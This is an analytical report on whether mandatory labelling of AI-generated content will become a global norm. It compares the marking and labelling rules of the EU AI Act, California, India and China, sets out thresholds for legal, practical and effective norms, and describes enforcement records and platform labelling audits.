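# Will mandatory labelling of AI output become a global norm?

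## What labelling laws require, and what would count as a global norm

A labelling mandate is a law that requires someone to identify AI-generated content as such, to people, machines or both. As of December 2026, the European Union, China, India and California all have one in force. The laws differ mainly in who must comply.

Suppose a local newspaper uses an image generator to illustrate an article on flood risk. The result is a photorealistic view of the town's market square under a metre of water, although no such flood has happened. The newspaper publishes the picture on its website, a reader copies it to Instagram, and a stranger sees it there without the article.

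The EU and California both require the provider of an AI system to put a machine-readable mark on the pictures it generates, meaning a signal of AI origin that software can read. The provider is the company that develops the system or offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, treats a company as a provider whether it charges for the system or gives it away. One kind of mark is the watermark, which is embedded in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording or the word choices of a text. Another is provenance metadata, a record stored in the file of which system made it and when, often with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The best-known standard for such records comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and is presented to users as Content Credentials.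 A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, so a picture can lose its metadata and keep its watermark. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the mark must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as that is feasible.

The newspaper is a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. A law can require deployers to add a label that people can see or hear, such as a caption, icon or spoken notice. The flood picture would count as a deepfake in the EU, because the definition there covers places and events as well as people. The provider's hidden mark would not be enough, because readers must be able to recognise a deepfake without special tools, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Someone who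 makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and shares it on social media does not have to label it, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). In China the same person would have to declare it, under the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

Lawmakers disagree most about what to require of platforms, the services such as Instagram that distribute other people's content. The AI Act puts no labelling duty on a company that merely passes content along, and the European Commission only "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. China requires platforms to check files for a mark and add their own notice. India requires platforms to detect, block and label synthetic audio-visual content, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells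 (2026), and forbids them to let users remove the label or the metadata, according to the legal news service SCC Online (2026). California will require large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users from 1 January 2027.

No law obliges the stranger on Instagram to look at a label, but a law can give her access to a detector, a tool that checks content for a particular provider's mark. California requires large providers to offer one free. A detector helps her only if she guesses which company's generator made the picture, and if that company's detector exists and works. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication that tests platforms' labelling, found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled five of the six.

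A few duties fall on companies that don't handle the AI output themselves. Chinese app stores must check the labelling documents of generative AI apps before listing them. From 2027, California bars websites that host models for download from knowingly offering a system that omits the required marks. From 2028, it extends marking to new cameras and phones, so that genuine photographs can also carry a record of their origin.

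### General and narrow duties

A labelling duty is general if it applies to content because an AI system made it, and narrow if it applies only to some use or subject, such as deepfakes, election advertising or chatbots. The AI Act contains both. Its marking duty covers nearly every kind of synthetic image, video, audio and text, with exceptions such as routine editing and source code. Separate duties cover chatbots, deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest. The general duty can apply where a narrow one does not. In one of the European Commission's examples, a family puts deepfakes of itself on a Christmas card, and the provider of the AI system must mark the images but the family does not have to label them.

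New York's disclosure duty is very narrow. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose performers invented entirely by AI, but only if they actually know an advertisement contains one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Billo (2026), a marketing company with an interest in the subject, points out in a press release that many American advertising campaigns are not covered by the New York, Californian or European rules.

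Narrow duties target a recognisable harm and exempt harmless pictures, but they require somebody to judge each case. To decide whether an image is a deepfake in the EU, a deployer has to consider how closely it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, what message it carries, and whether its intended audience would expect it to be authentic. A general duty avoids most of this judgement, and software can carry it out when the image is generated. But it covers the decorative border on a recipe card as well as a fake picture of a flood. A tally of "AI labelling laws" that mixes the two kinds of duty will make the norm look much more widespread than it is.

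### What the laws are for, and what came before them

Lawmakers state broadly similar aims. The EU AI Act's *Recital 133* cites misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, and the need for new ways to trace where information comes from. *Recital 136* adds harm to elections and civic debate. China's measures refer to the rights of citizens and organisations, the public interest and the "healthy development" of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill before it passed, gives the most concrete account. It cites a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after fraudsters staged a video call with a fake chief financial officer, and AI-generated calls in President Biden's voice that told between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents not to vote in a primary. It also cites pornographic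 deepfakes of schoolchildren. Labels would help in some of these cases more than others. A voter who hears that a recording is synthetic can discount it, but a fraudster will not label his own call, and a pornographic image humiliates its victim with or without a label.

The laws replaced a set of voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They pledged to work towards "a technical framework to help users distinguish" AI-generated sound and pictures from those of users (quoted by ANSI, the American standards institute, 2023). PBS reported that the White House meant the pledges as an immediate step ahead of a longer-term push. DW's *AI*, a news report on the agreement, carried a warning from the non-profit Common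 Sense Media that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Two years later that warning looked about half right. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies' public conduct against the whole list of pledges, of which watermarking was one, and gave OpenAI 83% and Apple, a later signatory, 13%. It also identified a design flaw, the lack of any mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

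By then binding rules were arriving. China's took effect on 1 September 2025 and India's on 20 February 2026. The EU's and California's both began to apply on 2 August 2026, although the EU gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Unlike the promises, these laws carry penalties. The EU's fines run up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

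### Three thresholds

"Global norm" could mean that most governments require labels, that most AI companies mark what their systems produce, or that people see labels on AI content. A forecast that doesn't separate these meanings could be called correct if any one of them came true, so each has its own test, to be judged on 31 December 2028 and again on 31 December 2030.

The legal norm exists if a general duty to mark or label AI output is in force in at least 12 of the 19 individual countries in the G20, the group of large economies. The duty must be national or EU-wide, so state and provincial laws do not count. Bills, voluntary codes and statutes whose compliance date has not yet arrived do not count either. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy. A law can qualify even if it exempts private users, routine editing or text. A law that covers only realistic content also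 qualifies if it includes people, places and events, and binds providers or platforms as well as the person who publishes. Under these rules, five of the required 12 countries already qualify, namely France, Germany, Italy, China and India.

The practical norm concerns companies. It exists if at least nine of the ten most used generators of images, video or audio put a machine-readable mark on their output by default, without the user switching it on, wherever they operate, including in countries with no labelling law. Independent estimates of monthly users determine the ten. The threshold is nine so that one generator without marks cannot decide the result. The test excludes text because California's marking duty does not cover it, and because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it far less clear how to watermark text than images.

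The effective norm exists if independent audits find visible labels on at least 80% of the AI images and videos posted to the largest platforms. The auditor must not work for a platform or a provider, must test at least five large platforms with users in many countries, and must count only labels that an ordinary viewer would see. The result comes from the most recent audit in the preceding twelve months. If two audits conflict, the one that covered the wider range of generators prevails. If no audit qualifies, the threshold counts as missed.

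In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found correct labels on 169. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. No platform reached 80%, and the March test was probably lenient because all its material came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, may leave no mark for a platform to find.

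Meeting one threshold does not guarantee meeting the next. Twelve countries could pass general duties while generators elsewhere went on producing unmarked files. Some of those duties might apply to platforms but not to providers. A provider could also mark output only for users in countries that require it, or ignore a law that nobody enforces. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%. That was more than a year before the EU's duties began to apply, so the figures show how much companies had to change but are weak evidence of whether they will comply. The ten largest generators should do better than the fifty, since they have more to lose from a fine. The practical norm might even come first, if a few big markets require marks and providers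 find it cheaper to run one version of their product everywhere.

The gap between a mark and a label is easier to document. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that in the March audit Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those images carried a mark in a standard metadata field, but the three platforms showed viewers no label. In the same audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, so labelling can work where a platform reads the mark that a generator writes. Still, losses at each step multiply. If nine in ten AI pictures left the generator with a mark, nine in ten of those marks survived editing and upload, and platforms turned nine in ten of the surviving marks into labels, viewers would see a label on about 73% of the pictures, too few to meet the effective norm.

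A federal duty in the United States has a separate forecast. The country is one of nineteen counted for the legal norm, and twelve others could meet the threshold without it. It matters far more for the other two norms, because American companies run the generators in Indicator's March audit and most of the platforms. California's law already binds any provider whose system is open to people in the state and has more than a million monthly users, which in practice covers the big companies, but a state law doesn't count towards the legal norm. Congress could extend such a duty to the whole country or override California's law. An override would leave the number of countries unchanged, but providers and platforms would lose one of their main legal reasons to mark and label.

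## The European Union's marking and labelling rules

France, Germany and Italy count towards the legal norm because of Article 50 of the AI Act, which imposes two duties on providers and two on deployers.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
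| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or alter images, video, audio or text | Put a machine-readable mark on the output and make it detectable | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by their biometric data | Tell the people exposed to them | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Deployers who make deepfakes or publish certain AI text | Add a visible label | 2 August 2026 |

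Article 50(3) covers systems such as a museum camera that sorts visitors by age. It does not concern the labelling of AI output and is not part of the forecast.

Article 50 is short, and most of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission approved on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the article as well as for companies, so they are the best available indication of how officials will interpret it.

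### Chatbots and AI agents

Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers customer-service bots, voice assistants, AI companions and humanoid robots. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. According to the European Commission, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with a person, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

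The main exemption is for cases where it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI, and the Commission reads it narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the foreseeable audience. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot on a shop's help page does not, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A separate exemption lets police use an undercover AI agent if the law authorises it, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must identify itself as AI.

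The notice has to appear where the conversation happens. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but companion apps, systems that children use and chatbots that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it.

### The provider's mark

Article 50(2) requires a provider to mark its output and to make sure that people who come across it can check for the mark, so a company that marks every picture but offers no way to read the mark breaks the law.

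Marking and detection methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. As the European Commission defines these terms, an effective method finds the provider's own marks, a reliable one does so accurately under normal conditions, and a robust one still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperable methods work across different companies' systems. The Commission sets no maximum error rate and no list of edits that a mark must survive, so a provider and a regulator could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the mark is good enough.

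The marking duty also does less for ordinary viewers than it first appears to. Article 50(5) requires providers and deployers to give people the required information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For the provider's mark, the Commission takes first exposure to mean the moment when somebody opens a detector to check a particular item. Someone who sees the flood picture on Instagram is therefore owed nothing under Article 50(5) until she checks it. The mark makes a visible label possible, but someone other than the provider has to supply that label.

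The AI Act does not oblige platforms to show labels, but a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate. They can do this by prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not AI made them, but they may choose other measures instead.

Viewers also do not get a single detector. Until common standards exist, a provider may rely on its own detection tool or a shared one, as long as it works with other providers' tools. The Commission wants this arrangement to be temporary and envisages a detector that works across providers and runs on the user's own device, but it sets no date for one.

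Two exemptions cover light editing. One is for systems that assist with standard editing, the other for systems that do not substantially alter what the user put in. The Commission's examples show roughly where the line runs:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Correcting grammar | Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
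| Colourising a black-and-white photograph | Removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning |
| Reducing noise in a recording | Synthesising speech in a particular person's voice |

Many editing tools make both minor edits and changes that affect meaning, and the duty does not apply to the minor edits. The provider therefore has to write software that determines whether a change affects meaning. Marking everything would be simpler, but then a real photograph with the red-eye removed would carry the same mark as an AI-generated image.

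The Commission also does not require marks on several kinds of output that are unlikely to deceive anyone, including single words, image captions and messages sent only between machines. When a studio uses an AI system in making a film, the system's provider must ensure that the final output is marked, but not the intermediate material. Metadata alone is enough for a car's navigation system if its output can't leave the car. The duty still applies to a generator released under an open-source licence, but not to publishing only the underlying model.

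### Labels on deepfakes and public-interest text

Article 50(4) is the only part of the AI Act that requires a visible label on content. Its definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that resemble "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic image of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't.

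The duty to label a deepfake applies whether or not the deployer meant to deceive. The picture does not have to fool an average member of its audience, which is the test for chatbots. It may be enough that it would fool children or elderly people who are likely to see it. This makes the duty wide, and it will affect advertisers most. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated landscape without a label, provided it does not mislead people about the car, but it needs a label if an AI image makes the product itself look better than it is. Similarly, in a film, an AI-generated prairie behind real actors is not a deepfake, but a digitally de-aged actor probably is.

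Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in artistic, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter duty applies only if the work's artistic, satirical or fictional character is evident to the audience. An image that mocks a politician's policy by placing him in an absurd scene qualifies. A picture of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical or fictional purpose, needs the ordinary label, as do realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary label applies. The Commission leaves the form of a suitable label in a song or feature film to case-by-case judgement.

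The rule for text is much narrower and applies only to text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as a storm warning or a summary of a town council's decision. It does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user. Public-interest text also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must deal with the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check or a second AI system's approval does not count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

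Most newspapers can meet those conditions with the editors they already have. The labelling requirement will apply mainly to sites that publish AI text without anyone taking responsibility for it, and those sites are the least likely to comply. An inspector can't tell from a web page whether anyone checked the article, so enforcement will depend on the publisher's records.

The editorial exemption does not cover pictures. If a local newspaper's editor carefully checks an AI-written article on flood risk, she can publish it without a label. An AI picture of the flooded market square published with the article still needs a label, even if she approved it.

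Each viewer must be able to notice the label on first seeing the content, so a notice at the start of a video is not enough if people are likely to join halfway through. Deployers should also take proportionate steps to keep the label in view, for instance in their contracts with distributors. But if the newspaper puts its label in the caption and a reader copies only the picture to Instagram, the picture appears there without the label. The reader is acting privately and breaks no EU labelling rule, and the platform is only encouraged to help.

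The duties can apply outside the EU. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists territorial scope among the points that the Commission clarified after its May draft. A deployer based elsewhere must comply if it foresees that people in the EU will see the content, as when it posts a deepfake on the open internet. A brand that commissions an advertisement without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

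### What changed in the summer of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and came into force six days before Article 50 began to apply. It postponed only the marking duty, and only for providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August. The new Article 111(4) gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply. Legislators wanted to give those companies time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

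A generator launched on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day. A chatbot already on sale in July that also generated images had to identify itself as AI from August and mark its images from December. A newspaper had to label its deepfakes from August, regardless of when the tool that made them was launched.

These dates are easy to confuse because the Omnibus did not postpone the labelling duties as a whole, but it did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images also took effect on 2 December 2026.

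Providers of older generators have been under the marking duty for only a few days. Indicator's audits of October 2025 and March 2026 and its detector tests of August 2026 all took place before the duty applied to them, so those results are a baseline for judging later ones.

Material from before August is mostly exempt. For text, the exemption depends on the date of publication, so an unreviewed article on public affairs that an AI system wrote in July needs a label if it is published in September. For deepfakes, the Commission has given two slightly different rules. Its guidelines exempt any deepfake generated before 2 August, but its question-and-answer document, *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), exempts only those "already made available" by then. A deepfake made in July and first published in September is therefore exempt under the guidelines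 but not under the question-and-answer document.

Companies had little time to work with the finished documents. The European Commission published its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, 53 days before the duties began to apply. The guidelines came out 13 days before that date, and the Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before it. The Commission responds in its questions and answers that the AI Act itself fixes the starting date, that the proposed grace period would help providers of existing systems, and that nobody has to label material retroactively.

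That is a reasonable answer to a large provider, which had known since 2024 that it would have to mark its output and then got four more months. It is a weaker answer to deployers, who got no grace period. They received the guidelines, with the worked examples of deepfakes, less than two weeks before they had to start labelling. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply formally only after translation into all the EU's languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) were available in 23 of the 24 official languages, all except Romanian.

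A provider can't avoid marking its output by arguing that it is too small, because the European Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective test that does not depend on a company's resources. A provider can still argue that a particular technique costs too much for the little it would add. It can also use another company's marking system, including one that the maker of the underlying model has already built in. This may remove most of the expense for a small firm that builds an app on a large provider's model.

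### The Code of Practice

Article 50 lets providers choose their marking technique, and they may use a single one if it meets the four standards. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 is more specific. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts two earlier drafts. Section 1 is for providers and Section 2 is for deployers. A company can sign either or both, but can't pick individual commitments within a section.

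Section 1 combines digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, according to IPTC's reading of the text, as relayed by the picture-industry association CEPIC. The watermark can remain if a screenshot strips out the metadata. Providers may also add fingerprinting or logging, which means keeping a registry of what the system has generated and checking suspect files against it.

The Code mixes firm promises with softer ones, as its metadata commitment shows. In the passages that IPTC (2026) quotes, signatories "will record" whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, and will sign and time-stamp that record, but they are only "encouraged" to include richer information. IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the description, although the Code doesn't name it. If that is right, the EU has in practice steered signatories to one industry standard without writing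 it into law.

According to the European Commission, supervisors will concentrate on whether a company that signed the Code has done what it sets out, and they may count the company's efforts in its favour when they set a fine. A signatory can still be in breach, because the recitals of the Omnibus state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company that does not sign must prove compliance in some other way. The Commission expects it to compare its own measures with the Code's and warns that it may face more requests for information.

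The code can't easily become binding, however. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission can still impose common rules, but only if it finds the code inadequate, and it has found this one adequate. There is currently no detailed technical standard that every provider in the EU must follow.

### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November the total had reached 266. Section 1 had 103 signatories and Section 2 had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both.

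The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. The deployers on the list are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have not signed the deployers' section.

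Several large names appear in neither section of the November list:

- xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI and Adobe, which offer image generators
- Runway, which specialises in video, and ElevenLabs, which specialises in voices
- Amazon and Apple
- the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Not signing the Code is weak evidence that a company doesn't mark its output. Signing is voluntary, the legal duty applies either way, and some non-signatories may mark their output as thoroughly as any signatory. But the practical norm allows only one unmarked generator among the ten most used, and more than one non-signatory could plausibly have a generator in that group. If so, meeting the norm depends on companies that have made no commitment under the Code.

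### Enforcement

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

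The Commission's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities share supervision. The AI Office alone supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many different purposes, if the system's provider or another company in the same group also made the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everyone else, including start-ups that build on other companies' models and deployers such as local newspapers. Who supervises a company whose model generates only images or voices may depend on whether that model counts as general-purpose.

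The enforcement arrangement for the big providers is fairly strong. Under the European Union's amended rules, the AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises and order a company to give it access to an AI system. It can also fine a company that doesn't comply up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach. A national authority that suspects a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

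Enforcement looks weaker for visible labels, which depend mostly on national authorities. In July 2026 the EU's legislators cited "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. They did not postpone the labelling of deepfakes, even though national authorities have to enforce most of it. Where a country's authority is not yet working, a newspaper or advertiser is legally required to label but has little reason to fear a check.

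A fine for unmarked output will probably take a while, even against a large provider. For generators that were on the market before August, the AI Office could not treat missing marks as a breach until 2 December. It must then send the company its preliminary findings before it decides. It can also end a case without a fine by accepting binding commitments from the company, so a count of fines alone would understate enforcement. It must publish decisions to accept commitments too, with the company's name.

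## China's labelling rules and their enforcement

China's labelling rules have been in force for 15 months, compared with four months for the EU's, so they offer a longer record of what a general mandate does in practice. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025 with the ministries of industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. The Measures set out who must do what, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how labels must look and how software should write the metadata.

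The Measures add detail to older labelling duties. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) traces these duties to 2019, when China first required labels on inauthentic AI-made audio and video. Regulations in 2021 required platforms to label unlabelled synthetic content they found. Rules on "deep synthesis" in 2022 extended labelling to text, images and virtual scenes.

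### What the labels must contain

Chinese law calls a visible label "explicit" and a machine-readable mark "implicit". A provider must write the machine-readable mark into the metadata of every file its system generates. It has to add a visible label only if the content could confuse or mislead the public, and OCPL points out that the rules do not clearly define confusion. The provider's visible label goes in a different place for each medium:

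| Medium | Position of the visible label |
|---|---|
| Text | At the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, or next to the text on the screen |
| Audio | A spoken notice or rhythmic signal at the beginning, at the end or in the middle, or a notice in the app |
| Images | A suitable place in the picture |
| Video | The opening frame and the area around the player, with further labels optional |
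| Virtual scenes | The opening screen, with further labels optional |

If users can download or export the content, the file must contain the visible label. This would help the stranger who sees the picture of the flooded market square on social media. A label that is part of the picture survives a screenshot, unless somebody crops it out.

Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, described two labels meant to spare people a longer notice in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, modelled on the "TM" of a trademark. Audio can carry the Morse code for the same two letters, short-long and short-short, but listeners will understand it only if they already know what the signal means.

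The metadata must include information on the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the item. The standard reserves further fields for security information, such as whether the metadata is intact, but companies can choose how to protect the metadata. A file can therefore comply even if its metadata is easy to rewrite.

The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces the official questions and answers, in which the CAC says this is because watermarking multimedia files is still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Also to save money, the Measures require a file to record only the last platform that distributed it. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on this point, but China's rules partly make up the difference by placing duties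 on everyone who handles the file afterwards.

### What a platform does with an upload

When somebody uploads a file, the platform first checks its metadata for a mark. If it finds none, it relies on what the uploader declares. If the uploader declares nothing, the platform may still notice a visible label in the content or other traces of AI generation. The wording of the notice that it adds next to the post depends on the evidence:

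| What the platform has | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the uploader | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |
| None of these | Nothing |

If a file has lost its metadata, the platform labels it only as content that "may be" AI-generated, even when the uploader honestly declares that it is. Whenever a platform adds a notice, it must also write its own name or code, a reference number and the content's status into the file's metadata. According to Inside Privacy (2025), a legal blog, that status is confirmed, possible or suspected. Another platform that later receives the file can read the status.

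The Measures are less clear about how hard a platform must look for AI content. OCPL reads them as requiring active detection, whereas Yu writes that the system does not make detection compulsory, because platforms have a limited ability to recognise AI content. The text fits Yu's reading better, since it specifies what a platform must do once it detects traces of AI, but not what share of AI content the platform must catch. The regulator has published guidance on detection, but OCPL describes it as non-binding and vague.

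The CAC has since become stricter about short videos. In May 2026 it ordered platforms to make uploaders choose a label before publishing, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The options are fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label required". The last option is for recordings of real life, and viewers do not see that label. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that platforms had until the end of May to build the function and until December to clean up their existing libraries. According to Zhang Xiaowen (2026), a commentator for a state-run news site, the AI label must appear within the first three seconds and fill at least 5% of the frame's width.

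A compulsory choice will catch people who forget to label, but someone who wants to deceive can select "no label required".

Some platforms were also slow to offer the choice. In early June, the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻 (CCTV News), tried to upload videos to twelve platforms that had been piloting the system since March. Ten required a label, but JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao published the video without asking for one (*六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026).

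### Users and unlabelled copies

Anyone who posts AI content must declare it using the platform's labelling function. The Measures also forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. They contain no penalties and leave punishment to existing laws.

Like the app stores, the CAC can check a provider's labelling before the public sees the product, because the provider must submit labelling materials when it registers an algorithm with the authorities or undergoes a safety assessment.

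Users can legally obtain a copy without a visible label if they ask for one, for instance because a large "AI" would spoil digital art. The provider must first make clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling and using the content properly. It must then keep logs, including who received the copy, for at least six months. The metadata must stay in the file, and before publishing, the user must declare that the content is AI-generated and add a visible label.

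OCPL found that ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and CapCut, handles copies without visible labels differently from product to product. Dramart, a service for making short dramas, explains the legal requirements to users who choose an unlabelled copy. Dreamina, an image and video generator, labels what free users make and offers unlabelled copies as a paid feature. The overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 leaves out the visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

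Labelling would become a global norm in practice sooner if companies ran one version of a product everywhere, but ByteDance evidently finds it worthwhile to run two. Hidden labels might spread abroad more easily than visible ones, since customers have less reason to object to them.

Users who don't want to pay or ask can remove the label themselves. OCPL found free removal tools on GitHub and paid services on the shopping site Taobao, despite the ban.

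### Enforcement from 2025 to 2026

The CAC enforces its rules mainly through campaigns, in which it names targets, has platforms look for violations and publishes totals. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Xiong reports in *The Label Mandate* that the authorities also removed over 960,000 items and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The labelling rules were not yet in force, so these figures don't measure compliance with them.

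Several large companies had announced or introduced labelling measures by the time the rules took effect on 1 September. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) names the developers DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu among them. Zhipu's chatbot, for example, displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to text that users copied.

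In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, the technology news site TechNode reported. The CAC presented the action as a campaign against unlabelled AI content, but the violations included invented stories and the impersonation of public figures. Seedance 2.0 was going viral that same week, partly because users could download its videos without watermarks (ChinaTalk, *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*). Xiaohongshu, known abroad as Rednote, then said it would limit the reach of AI posts that their authors had not labelled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*).

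The clearest labelling case came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC announced action against ByteDance's CapCut, Dreamina and chat app Maoxiang for failing to label AI content properly. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists inquiries, orders to fix the problem, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, but no company fine. These sanctions are mild for a company of ByteDance's size, but the CAC can have an app removed from stores or shut down if its owner refuses to change it.

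Two days later the CAC began a four-month campaign with much wider aims. CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) names disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of literary classics and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values. The regulator published results for each phase:

- The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, 6 million items and 26,000 accounts, and took over 1,300 AI goods off sale, according to 法治网's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026), a report on a legal news site. Poor labelling was one target, alongside unregistered models, weak safety filters and the poisoning of training data.
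- The second phase removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, as Xinhua reported on 2 September. By late July platforms in Shanghai alone had removed 1.74 million posts, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026).

The second total is smaller than the first, so the CAC appears to have counted the phases separately. The two totals add up to about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts.

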